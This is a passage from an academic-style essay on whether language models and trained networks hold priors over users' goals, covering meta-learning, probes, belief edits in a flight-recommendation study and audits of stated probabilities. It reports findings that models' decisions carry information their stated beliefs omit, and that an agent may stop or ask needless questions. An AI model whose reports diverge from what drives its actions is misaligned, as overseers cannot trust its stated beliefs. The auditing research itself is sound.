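For a realist about representation, a network with no suitable internal state has no prior, even if its choices look Bayesian. The argument for this view is that a represented prior explains why certain responses belong together and helps predict what else will change when further training alters one of them. For example, if the prior in a hand-built Bayesian program is changed from 0.7 to 0.2, the program leaves the papers alone before any hint. After a grumble, it asks instead of discarding them, and it also predicts fewer grumbles. In a lookup table, each of these responses would have to be rewritten separately.

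The network's output probabilities may not be this state. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that they concern the next token (a word or piece of a word), not how strongly the model believes a whole proposition. A model that gives "discard" a probability of 0.7 as the next word may be sure about the user's goal and unsure about the phrasing.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation in a language model, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the criteria for beliefs about facts, but the criteria also apply to probabilities of goals.

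| Criterion | What it asks of a representation | Does an as-if prior meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Possibly, depending on the utility scales the observer assumes |
| Coherence | It obeys the laws of probability and survives rewording | It obeys the laws by construction, but rewording needs a test |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Only by analogy, if one method of inference from choices works across subjects |
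| Use | The model relies on it to produce its outputs | No |

An as-if prior can pass the accuracy test merely because of the payoffs an observer assumes. If 70 percent of users want the papers gone, an observer who assumes the original payoffs will infer a matching prior of 0.7, while one who assumes larger stakes for θ2 will infer a prior of 0.95 from the same choices.

The prior's coherence is partly automatic, because the observer wrote it down as a probability distribution. It is more informative to test whether an assistant that seems to have a prior of 0.7 about "papers" still seems to have it when the user calls them "documents".

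An as-if prior fails the requirement of use because the observer calculated it from the network's outputs, so it cannot have helped produce them. The network might also represent a prior with the same value, but showing that takes further evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the kind of evidence they want with a model asked what to take out in the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

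None of the criteria is enough alone. A state could be accurate because it tracks what is easy to verify online, which matches the truth on any practical set of test questions. With goals, a state might track whether human raters would approve of discarding the papers, rather than whether the user wants them discarded. The two might match throughout training but could differ for a user whose tastes the raters did not share.

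Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require internal representations. They look inside language models for practical reasons. A model cannot collect the winnings from a bet, and it may not care about money, but researchers can inspect and edit its internal activity. They also considered the behavior of language models too limited to support an interpretation. This reason has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents and produce much more behavior to interpret.

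A distribution over goals must also change with evidence to count as a prior, and the four criteria don't require this. They concern beliefs at a single time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs must change in an orderly way. A network might hold a state that scores well on all four criteria at the start of a conversation and then never revise it in response to the user's complaints.

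### The prior as a modeling device

Deflationists use priors without claiming that the network believes anything. Karni and Schmeidler's convention for scaling utilities is deflationary in this sense, and so is Marklund and colleagues' treatment of an installed prior as just a component of the algorithm being evaluated. Every matching pair of prior and payoffs gives the same forecasts, so a deflationist can choose a prior of 0.7 because it makes the arithmetic easy.

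Keeling and Street (2024), however, argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to a language model generally mean it literally, as a description that could be true or false. They think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the experimental techniques may not track these states even if they exist, in which case most published attributions would be false.

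A deflationist could accept the warning and advise researchers to claim less. But then nobody could safely reuse the number outside the model that produced it, because it was chosen for convenience.

### Is the prior simply the training distribution?

A more concrete proposal is that a network's prior is the mix of goals it was trained on. The best argument for this comes from meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it can use its memory to adapt to a new one without changing its parameters.

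Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, begin with prediction. Each round of training draws a task θ from p(θ) and then a sequence x from P(x|θ). The network never sees θ. It predicts the sequence one item at a time, and its loss is −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The average loss is

−Σ p(θ) Σ P(x|θ) log π(x) = −Σ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ p(θ) P(x|θ).

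The outer sum on the left runs over tasks, and the task disappears on the right because the loss depends only on the sequence. A standard result of information theory says that this quantity is smallest when π(x) = P(x). The best predictor therefore uses a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by p(θ). Its prediction for the next item, given the past, is

Σ p(θ|past) P(next|θ, past), summed over every θ.

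These weights are the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. A network that only learned to predict well therefore behaves as if it had started with the prior p(θ) and updated it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that this mixture is the only predictor that minimizes expected loss.

Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal probability of heads after n tosses, k of them heads, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The network's memory states, when plotted, formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a point for each pair of heads and tails counts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, later found that such networks behave like ideal Bayesian agents and have similar computational structures.

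The coin example also shows why it can be hard to say whether a network represents its prior. The memory has to track the counts of heads and tails, but the prior enters only through the 1 and the 2 in the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2). A predictor with a prior favoring fairly balanced coins could keep the same counts and use (k + 5)/(n + 10). Both would give heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss, but after one head the first would give 2/3 and the second 6/11. In a trained network, this difference could lie entirely in the parameters that turn counts into predictions. The network would then have a state that represents its evidence but none that represents its prior, although the speed at which it learns would still reveal the prior.

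### Why the mix of goals is not enough

The argument from prediction does not carry over unchanged to an assistant that trains on rewards. Let V(π,θ) be the average payoff of policy π for users with objective θ, as before. If a developer draws the goals in the papers example 70:30 and uses the original payoffs, training aims to maximize

J(π) = 0.7 V(π,θ1) + 0.3 V(π,θ2).

Now suppose the developer draws them 95:5 and multiplies every payoff under θ2 by 57/7. The objective becomes

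J′(π) = 0.95 V(π,θ1) + 0.05 × (57/7) V(π,θ2)
= 0.95 V(π,θ1) + (2.85/7) V(π,θ2)
= (19/14) J(π).

The second objective is 19/14 times the first, so both rank all policies identically. A policy that discards the papers after a grumble and otherwise leaves them scores 1.98 in the first training and about 2.69 in the second. A policy that always discards them scores 1 in the first and about 1.36 in the second. This applies the general rescaling of prior and utilities to the training itself.

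Ideal training could therefore produce the same network in both cases, as with the assistants trained on cottages and towers. One could still identify the prior with the mix of goals and accept that two identical networks have different priors. The prior would then be a fact about a network's history, and could not explain anything the network does.

Whether behavior reveals the prior depends on the kind of training. Ortega and colleagues also describe agents that learn by predicting what an expert would do, where the expert knows θ and the agent does not. In the papers example, the expert discards the papers under θ1 and leaves them under θ2. Before any hint, the ideal imitator would discard the papers 70 percent of the time and leave them the other 30 percent. It would never ask, because an expert who knows the goal never needs to. Multiplying the payoffs under θ2 by 57/7 would not change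 what the expert does. After training on a 95:5 mix of goals, the imitator would discard the papers 95 percent of the time, so its behavior would reveal how often each goal came up.

Even for an imitator or a predictor, the mix is the prior only if every example has the same weight in the loss. Giving θ2 examples extra weight has the same effect on the ideal network as drawing them more often. With a 95:5 mix and a weight of 57/7 on θ2, the ideal imitator would again discard the papers 70 percent of the time.

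Developers may also change the mix for reasons unrelated to how common a goal is. Ortega and colleagues point out that making the mix depend on how well the agent performs can produce risk-sensitive agents. For example, a developer might show an assistant more users who want their papers kept because the assistant serves those users badly. The higher frequency would then reflect caution, and an observer would be wrong to interpret it as a belief about users.

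### Real training

All of these results describe the best possible network. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network's predictions will be nearly indistinguishable from those of an explicit Bayesian only if the network is expressive enough and training fully converges. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* calls it far from clear that networks with memory meet either condition.

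With a finite number of training episodes, sampling error could make two networks behave differently even if their training is equivalent in theory and their developers aimed at the same policy. In 1,000 episodes, a goal with a 5 percent chance comes up 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. With the multiplied payoffs, a variation of that size is like moving the prior to between 0.67 and 0.73 at the original payoffs. Drawing the goals 70:30 would narrow that range to about 0.69 to 0.71.

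Limited capacity makes it harder for a network to be Bayesian, because in the worst case the number of responses it has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the history. The 2,047 possible histories of up to ten coin tosses reduce to 66 pairs of counts, but the possible histories of a conversation may not reduce in this way. Limited capacity still does not help distinguish frequency from stakes. J′ is proportional to J for every policy, so the best policy available to a small network is also the same in both trainings.

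A fixed penalty can distinguish the two trainings. Suppose the developer penalizes the network for departing from a reference policy, and a given departure has the same penalty in both trainings. The payoffs have 19/14 times as much weight in the second training, so the penalty restrains the network less.

Training may do little to determine how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs. The coin network was trained on sequences of ten tosses, and Ortega and colleagues note that such a network's behavior on longer sequences depends on how it generalizes. An assistant trained only on grumbles and silence might treat a joke about the mess as either one. Two assistants with the same training could respond differently, and their training would not determine whether the difference lay in their priors or their likelihoods. Networks that start from different random parameters can also learn different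 systems of memory states, so their internals may differ even where their behavior is the same.

For a chatbot, there may be no definite mix of human goals to begin with, since nobody draws the goals from a list and those of the people who wrote its training text may differ in proportion from those of its raters. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with a finite memory can learn to adapt even from one long stream of data. Some memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches between its occurrences act like separate tasks. What counts as a task therefore depends partly on the network's own memory, and Ortega and colleagues warn that developers cannot easily control what the network learns this way.

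### What each account would count as evidence

An interpretivist would fit one prior and one set of payoffs to some of the network's choices, then test whether they predict its other choices when the stakes, remarks and stated probabilities are new. The case for attributing that prior to the network would be weaker if each situation required a different prior, or if a simpler rule predicted the choices equally well. The network's internals would matter only as another source of predictions.

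A realist would take this kind of success as a reason to look for an internal state that tracks the probabilities of goals across wordings and subjects, responds to evidence, and changes the network's choices when altered. Altering the state could also distinguish between two assistants that ordinarily make the same choices. If an experimenter could set the represented probability of θ1 to 0.6 in both, the assistant with the original payoffs would still ask before any hint, while the one that had a prior of 0.95 and larger stakes under θ2 would leave the papers alone.

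A deflationist only needs to know whether the model forecasts well for the purpose at hand, and would drop the prior if another description forecast better. Someone who identifies the prior with the training distribution would want the developer's records of how often each goal appeared in training. To predict behavior from those records, they would also need the reward sizes, the loss weights, and a measure of how close training came to its optimum.

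These standards can give different answers for the same network. Suppose an assistant trained on the 95:5 mix also predicts how users will react, and it predicts that 87 percent of them will grumble. Its training records and its predictions both imply a prior of 0.95. A realist would agree if the state that produces the predictions also guided its choices. An observer who saw only the choices and assumed the original payoffs would report 0.7.

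## What do measurements inside networks show?

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it represents a prior, since a lookup table can make the same choices as a Bayesian program. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, each layer reads a list of numbers for every token and adds to those numbers. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and most of the measurements below come from it.

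### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a formula for estimating a quantity from a network's activity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activity a on each, and labels each input with the quantity, such as the posterior an ideal Bayesian would have. Regression then finds the weights w and constant c that make w·a + c as close as possible to the labels. If the formula also predicts the labels of new inputs accurately, researchers call the quantity decodable.

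Being able to decode a posterior from a network's activity is weak evidence that the network uses the corresponding prior. Suppose the activity includes a number g, which is 1 if the user has grumbled about the papers and 0 if the user has stayed silent. For an assistant with a prior of 0.7, the posterior is then exactly 0.25 + 0.625g. A probe could decode it perfectly, even from a lookup table that stores g only to find the right row. A second probe, using 0.73 + 0.25g, would decode the posterior for a prior of 0.95 just as well. Both probes would succeed even if g had no effect on the network's choices.

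In an intervention, the experimenter changes the network's activity by copying in activity from another run ("patching") or adding a chosen direction to it ("steering"), then checks whether the output changes as predicted. If changing g from 0 to 1 makes the assistant discard the papers, the assistant uses g. The lookup table would pass this test too, but a partial edit could distinguish it from a posterior. Suppose an assistant leaves the papers after silence and discards them after a grumble. If its activity represents a posterior, setting that activity halfway between the two states should make it ask, whereas the lookup table has no row for the intermediate state.

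*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which tests whether behavior stays the same when an edit leaves the hypothesized quantity unchanged. If a sigh and a grumble are equally strong evidence for θ1, swapping the activity after one for the activity after the other should not change the network's choice. If the choice does change, something besides the posterior affects it.

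### Networks that learn to predict

The clearest results come from small networks on tasks where researchers can calculate the ideal beliefs. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with memory on 14 tasks, such as predicting coin tosses or choosing between two slot machines. They tried to translate each network's states into those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and the agent's states into the network's, then checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. Translating from the network to the agent worked very well, but translating from the agent to the network sometimes failed, probably because the networks kept distinctions that an ideal agent ignores, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

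In the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched the ideal agent's states about as closely as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, so a flexible decoder can recover nearly anything about the past. A match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

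Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. An observer who knows the rules of such a process but cannot see its state can keep a probability distribution over the states and update it after each symbol. For one process with three hidden states, these distributions form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Linear regression on the network's 64-dimensional activity recovered the same fractal. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the rest, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the distributions used as labels.

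A second process had 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction of the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less closely matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

Later researchers edited the beliefs that networks represent. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the experimenters replaced all or part of a transformer's represented belief about one of two interacting agents with a belief from a different sequence. They compared the resulting predictions with what Bayes' rule implies for the edited beliefs, and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and had not just memorized the predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State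 Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a belief determines the next-token prediction, so editing the belief also edits the prediction, and any effect might come from the prediction alone. In that paper's experiments, steering in a direction that changed the belief but preserved the prediction still had a distinctive effect on the models' internal activity.

A direction that looks like a belief may also carry less information than a belief would. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found such a direction in 45 trained networks. It encoded which way the evidence pointed but not how much evidence there was. In the papers example, a second grumble would leave the value along this direction unchanged, although the posterior should rise from 0.875 to about 0.95.

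These prediction tasks have no payoffs, so nothing in them can offset a change in the prior. An assistant has to use its beliefs to make choices for someone, and researchers have studied that step most thoroughly in a flight-booking task.

### The flight task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user's preferences θ were four numbers, one for each feature, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where −1 on price meant a strong preference for cheap flights. There were 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose four numbers were all 0. A flight's utility was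 the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the user's number for that feature.

The researchers also wrote an ideal assistant in ordinary code. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users, rules out those whose preferences conflict with the choices so far, averages the preferences of the rest, and recommends the best flight according to that average. After five rounds, it matched the user's choice 81 percent of the time, while the language model Gemma 2 9B did so 37 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

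Qiu and colleagues then trained two copies of Gemma on 6,240 conversations each. The oracle-taught copy learned to recommend the flight the user wanted. The Bayesian-taught copy learned to recommend the flight the ideal assistant would have recommended, even when that assistant was wrong. After five rounds, the oracle-taught copy matched the user's choice 61 percent of the time and the Bayesian-taught copy 76 percent.

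The training signal contains a prior, and changing that prior changed the result. The model trained on the ideal assistant reached 71 percent when the assistant started from Gemma's own stated expectations about users, and 66 percent when it started from the opposite expectations. The signal also depends on how strong the users' possible preferences are. Suppose the ideal assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to a user who weakly prefers cheap flights (−0.5 on price) and 0.4 to one who strongly prefers expensive ones (1 on price). The average preference on price is then 0.1, so the assistant recommends the expensive flight, although the user will probably choose the cheap one. An observer who assumed that the assistant was only trying to match the user's choice would infer the wrong prior from this recommendation.

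Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate each user's preferences from 1 to 5, and worked out which flight those ratings implied. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, the implied flight matched the model's own recommendation 81 percent of the time. After the same training, Qwen 2.5 7B recommended the right flight 68 percent of the time, but its ratings implied the right one only 36 percent of the time. A model's elicited beliefs can therefore be nearly useless even when its recommendations are good.

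### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the insides of these models, mainly the three versions of Gemma. They set four requirements, each stricter than the last.

| Requirement | Measure | Bayesian-taught | Oracle-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act like a Bayesian | Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represent the beliefs | Error of the decoded belief (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
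| Act on the beliefs | Accuracy after an edit to the belief (0.5 if the edit does nothing) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Compute choices from the beliefs | Agreement gained by applying the ideal rule to the decoded beliefs | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The Bayesian-taught model resembled a Bayesian even in its mistakes. When it disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the assistant's last choice 17 percent. Its uncertainty also correlated with the ideal assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-taught model.

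For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to recover the ideal assistant's probabilities for each feature. The probes began to work at about layer 15 of 42 in both trained models and recovered almost nothing from the original Gemma. This control matters because Mikulik and colleagues found that probes can succeed even on untrained networks.

But across test conversations, the error in the decoded belief did not predict how far the model's choice probabilities were from the ideal assistant's. The error in a decoded *policy*, which the researchers obtained by probing for the choice itself, did predict this distance. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn against concluding that beliefs are irrelevant, because a model may also do badly when its beliefs are right but the three flights are almost equally good. Conversely, a badly wrong belief about price does no harm if all three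 flights cost about the same.

They therefore edited the beliefs directly. To make the model believe that a user liked long flights, for example, they averaged its activity over the 500 training conversations in which the ideal assistant was most convinced of this. Just after the model learned the user's fourth choice, they blended this average with its current activity in equal parts. They then checked whether its fifth recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would have changed, and stayed the same when the ideal assistant's would have. The score of 0.77 is the average of these two success rates. Random activity of the same size had almost no effect.

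The edit ends before the model has read all three new flights, so it cannot simply insert a recommendation. This removes much of the concern that it acts on the choice directly. The edit had to cover 8 layers and 33 tokens, because changing a single position had no effect. In the upper layers, the belief could still be decoded, but editing it there no longer affected the recommendation, so a successful probe could easily have pointed to the wrong layers.

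The oracle-taught model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers replaced its beliefs with the Bayesian-taught model's. That was still below the Bayesian-taught model's 0.77, so the oracle-taught model made less use of the same beliefs. The opposite swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score to 0.61.

For the last requirement, the researchers fed the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's own formula. For the Bayesian-taught model, this raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as the formula could. The oracle-taught model gained 0.09, which suggests it had relevant beliefs it was not fully using. This comparison separates mistakes in belief from mistakes in the decision rule, which choices alone could not do. This matters because networks can learn other decision rules. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*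 (2022) describes training methods that make agents sensitive to risk, or to their own lack of knowledge, where an ideal Bayesian would be neutral.

### How much the flight study establishes

The evidence that the Bayesian-taught Gemma uses beliefs about users is good but limited. The models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2024. Editing the beliefs also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, though less well, and had almost no effect on Qwen. The Bayesian-taught Qwen gained 0.07 from the ideal formula, about as much as its oracle-taught counterpart, so it was not making full use of its decoded beliefs. The comparison between the two Gemmas may also favor the Bayesian-taught one, because the researchers chose which layers and tokens to edit to suit that model.

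The task also leaves out most of what makes human goals hard to study. The researchers can list all 624 possible users, and the simulated users never choose against their own preferences. When Qiu and colleagues recruited real people, only about 60 percent of their choices fitted the preferences they had stated. Nobody has a list of the possible goals of an ordinary chatbot's users, or an ideal assistant to supply the labels for a probe.

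The "prior" in these experiments is the belief after four rounds, not the distribution the model starts with. A probe trained on one network cannot learn the starting prior, because probes learn from differences between inputs and the starting prior is the same in every conversation. The researchers could label the starting prior as uniform only because they had built the teacher that way.

The model may not even keep a running posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the paths that carry information between tokens. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model had to collect all its evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it had to update round by round. The model therefore seems closer to reprocessing the whole conversation before each recommendation than to updating a stored estimate. If so, its prior could lie only in its parameters, as it could in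 the network that predicted coin tosses.

### Can anyone read a goal from the weights?

If the starting prior is in the parameters, researchers might look for it by comparing the parameters of many networks. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested a similar method on goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance.

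Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because the same goal can take so many forms. They acknowledge that the failure might come from their classifiers, and there is good reason to think so. A network's weights determine its output for every input, so if the two tasks require different outputs for some inputs, anyone could identify a network's task by running it on a few of them. The weights therefore contain the information, but in a form the classifiers could not use. Reordering 10 hidden units gives more than 3.6 million lists of weights that all compute the same function, and 1,000 examples are far too few to learn to ignore such differences.

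Probing a network's activity avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher fits the probe to one network while it processes known inputs. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the flight study. It does make it less likely that a universal decoder could recover an unfamiliar network's prior from its weights. Researchers could test a narrower version of this idea on pupils whose teachers had different priors, by checking whether the pupils' activity before the first round predicts which teacher they had.

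Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments is harder to dismiss. They imagine a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings. Similarly, the state that Tsvilodub and colleagues edited could stand for what the user wants or for what the user tends to pick. The two are always the same in the simulation, so no measurement there could distinguish them. The difference could matter a great deal for an assistant that serves real people.

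### Does internal access separate the prior from the stakes?

A probe cannot do it alone. In the papers example, the log odds on θ1 after any evidence h are

ln(prior odds) + ln(P(h|θ1)/P(h|θ2)).

Changing the prior from 0.7 to 0.95 adds ln(57/7), or about 2.1, to this sum whatever the evidence. If w·a + c predicts the log odds under the first prior, w·a + c + 2.1 predicts them under the second with the same errors. Regression fits the constant to labels that depend on the prior the researcher assumed. With more objectives, a probe with one adjustable constant for each can fit any change of prior by changing those constants.

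Some probes, such as Shai and colleagues' regressions, predict probabilities directly and may fit one prior better than another. But a better fit could just reflect how the network stores its information, since a network that stored log odds would fit differently from one that stored probabilities.

The flight task has its own ambiguity, even with the utilities held fixed. For 80 of the 624 users, the list also includes a half-strength twin, with every number halved. Twins always choose the same flights, so no evidence can distinguish them, and a half-strength twin contributes half as much to the average preference. Suppose we remove the 80 half-strength twins, make each full-strength twin 1.5 times as probable as any other user, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The ideal assistant still makes the same recommendations in every possible conversation, but the probability that a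 user cares equally about every feature that matters to them falls from about 26 percent to 21 percent. Training on those recommendations therefore could not have taught the network one of these priors rather than the other, and Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their probes only on labels from the original, uniform prior.

The ideal recommendation depends only on four averages, one for each feature, and each average combines probability with strength of preference. An average of −0.5 on price could mean that the user certainly has a weak preference for cheap flights, or that the user is equally likely to have a strong preference or none. An edit that changes the recommendation shows that the network uses something like these averages, but not how it divides them into probabilities and strengths.

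Training a model to write down its beliefs does not necessarily help either. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model recommends films after writing out its estimate of the user's preferences and the utility of each candidate film. This makes its reasoning easier to follow, but the estimate is again an average over possible preferences.

Interventions can run into the same ambiguity as probes. If an experimenter could set the represented probability of θ1 to exactly 0.6, they could distinguish the assistant with a prior of 0.7 from the one with a prior of 0.95 and larger stakes under θ2. But the experimenter sets a pattern of activity and has to decide what probability it represents. The pattern that represents 0.6 according to the first probe represents about 0.92 according to the second. Given the payoffs that go with each reading, the assistant should ask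 in both cases, so its response doesn't favor either reading.

Interventions can still show which quantities a choice depends on. They can also help identify the prior if the network predicts what users will do, because predictions do not depend on payoffs. Suppose one internal state affects both the assistant's choices and the probability it gives to a grumble. When the experimenter pushes this state to one extreme, the assistant predicts a grumble with probability 0.9, and at the other extreme, 0.3. These are the assistant's own likelihoods. If it predicts a grumble with probability 0.72 without intervention, its prior must be 0.7, by the same calculation as when the grumble served as a proxy. The stakes then follow from its ordinary choices.

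This method needs the network to behave sensibly at both extremes, but such strong edits may push its activity outside the range it was trained on. It also needs the same state to drive both predictions and choices. An edit can test whether the same state drives both, but training doesn't guarantee that it does. Qiu and colleagues trained their models only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so nothing in that training tied the models' expectations about users' words to their recommendations.

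If an edit changes the assistant's choices but not its predictions, the edited state may be only a decision weight that combines probability and stakes. Another part of the network may still encode expectations about users, but those would not be the prior behind its choices. If no other state supplies probability and stakes separately, better instruments would not find them, because the ambiguity would come from how the network works. A reported prior of 0.7 would then reflect only a convention for dividing the weight into probability and stakes.

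## How far can an audit test a claim about a model's uncertainty over goals?

Developers already publish claims about their models' uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, "suggesting Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty."

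Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Many stops also have little to do with the user's goal. Claude, which classified the reasons itself, attributed only 13 percent of stops to vague or incomplete requests and another 12 percent to missing credentials or access. The largest group, 35 percent, offered the user a choice between approaches, which could reflect doubt about what the user wanted or about the code.

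The claim could mean that Claude tends to stop where it would otherwise go wrong. An auditor could test this by letting copies of the agent carry on without asking at the points where the original stopped. The claim would be false if the copies did what the user wanted as often at those points as elsewhere. The doubled rate of questions on complex tasks doesn't rule this out, because those tasks tend to have more steps, so even an agent that stopped at random would stop more often during them.

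The claim could also mean that Claude assigns probabilities to what the user might want and asks clarifying questions because of those probabilities. The questions alone can't establish this, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask them when a task is ambiguous, and an agent could learn to react to vague wording without keeping any probabilities. An auditor needs something to compare with the questions, and the obvious candidate is an elicited belief, the probability the model states when asked.

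### Asking for a probability and a decision

The wording of an auditor's prompt affects what the audit can show. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification whenever the rating reaches a threshold. This may elicit useful questions, but the instruction creates the link between ratings and questions, so the link isn't evidence that uncertainty was guiding the agent before it received the instruction.

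In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using separate conversations. They give a model a description x of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has some condition. In a fresh conversation with the same description, they ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The model can't make its decision fit the probability it stated, because the second conversation doesn't include the first. The researchers then compare both answers with the truth θ, here whether the patient has the condition.

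The experiment covered four tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants), with 200 cases per task and five repetitions per case. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either high or minimal reasoning. Counting the two GPT-5 settings separately gives 16 model-task pairs.

One suggested use is to find out why a medical agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. The same two explanations could also account for the reasoning models that asked fewer clarifying questions when they were allowed to reason for longer. A trustworthy stated belief would help to decide between them.

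### Does the decision reveal more than the stated probability?

If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should contain everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects what it does. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should then carry no further information about who is ill:

P(θ | stated probability, decision) = P(θ | stated probability).

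Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.7 probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 60 of them and defers on the other 40. If 70 of the 100 are ill, the stated probability is calibrated. But if 48 of the 60 diagnosed patients are ill (80 percent) and only 22 of the other 40 (55 percent), the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues write that such models must "know more than they say". A model with badly calibrated probabilities can still pass this test, as long as its decisions give no further information about who is ill.

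All 16 pairs failed. The researchers estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much the decision reduces uncertainty about the truth once the stated probability is known. It is 0 if the equation above holds. The estimates ranged from 0.02, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, to 0.42, for Llama on colic, and every confidence interval lay above 0. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures.

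The gap looks smaller on a second measure. The researchers trained a standard prediction method to predict the condition from the stated probability, then added the decision as an input. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of about 5 percent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15 percent for Llama. In half of the 16 pairs, the improvement was not clearly above zero. For the stronger models, the reductions were larger on heart disease, at 10 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18 percent with minimal reasoning and 22 percent for DeepSeek R1.

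A model can fail this test even if its beliefs are fairly close to the ones it states. In the example of the 100 patients, the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to some patients and 0.55 to others, report 0.7 for all of them, and diagnose only the first group. Random variation in its answers would have a similar effect. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probabilities typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. An auditor could average many answers to each question before running the test and see how much of the failure disappears.

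### Do the decisions move with the stated probability?

A stated probability could contain all the relevant information and still be unrelated to the decision. For example, a model that chose at random would pass the first test, because its choices would carry no information about the patient. The second test therefore checks that choices shift in a sensible direction as the stated probability rises.

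For each action a, let d(a) be its utility if the condition is present minus its utility if the condition is absent. In the papers example, with "the user wants the papers gone" in place of the condition, d is 10 for discarding, 4 for asking and 0 for leaving. The test looks at the average

Σ q(a|p) d(a), summed over the actions,

where q(a|p) is how often the model takes action a when it states the probability p. This average must not fall as p rises, and it must strictly rise wherever the mix of actions changes. An assistant that left the papers at 0.2, asked at 0.5 and discarded them at 0.9 would pass, with averages of 0, 4 and 10. One that left them at 0.2, discarded them at 0.5 and left them again at 0.8 would fail, since no values of d can make the average rise twice.

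The auditor doesn't have to know d. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups and search for the values of d, scaled from 0 to 1, that make the smallest rise between neighboring groups as large as possible. A result above 0 means some utilities produce a rise between every pair of neighboring groups.

In 9 of the 16 model-task pairs, the whole confidence interval was above 0. Six more were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way but may sometimes have stayed flat. Llama on the fever task was the only clear violation. No model's interval was entirely above 0 on the diabetes task.

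These tests reveal little about a model that nearly always makes the same decision. An assistant that asked about the papers every time would pass the first test whatever it stated, because an action that never changes carries no information and cannot move the wrong way. An auditor should therefore check that the decisions vary before treating a pass as evidence for the claim.

### What passing proves

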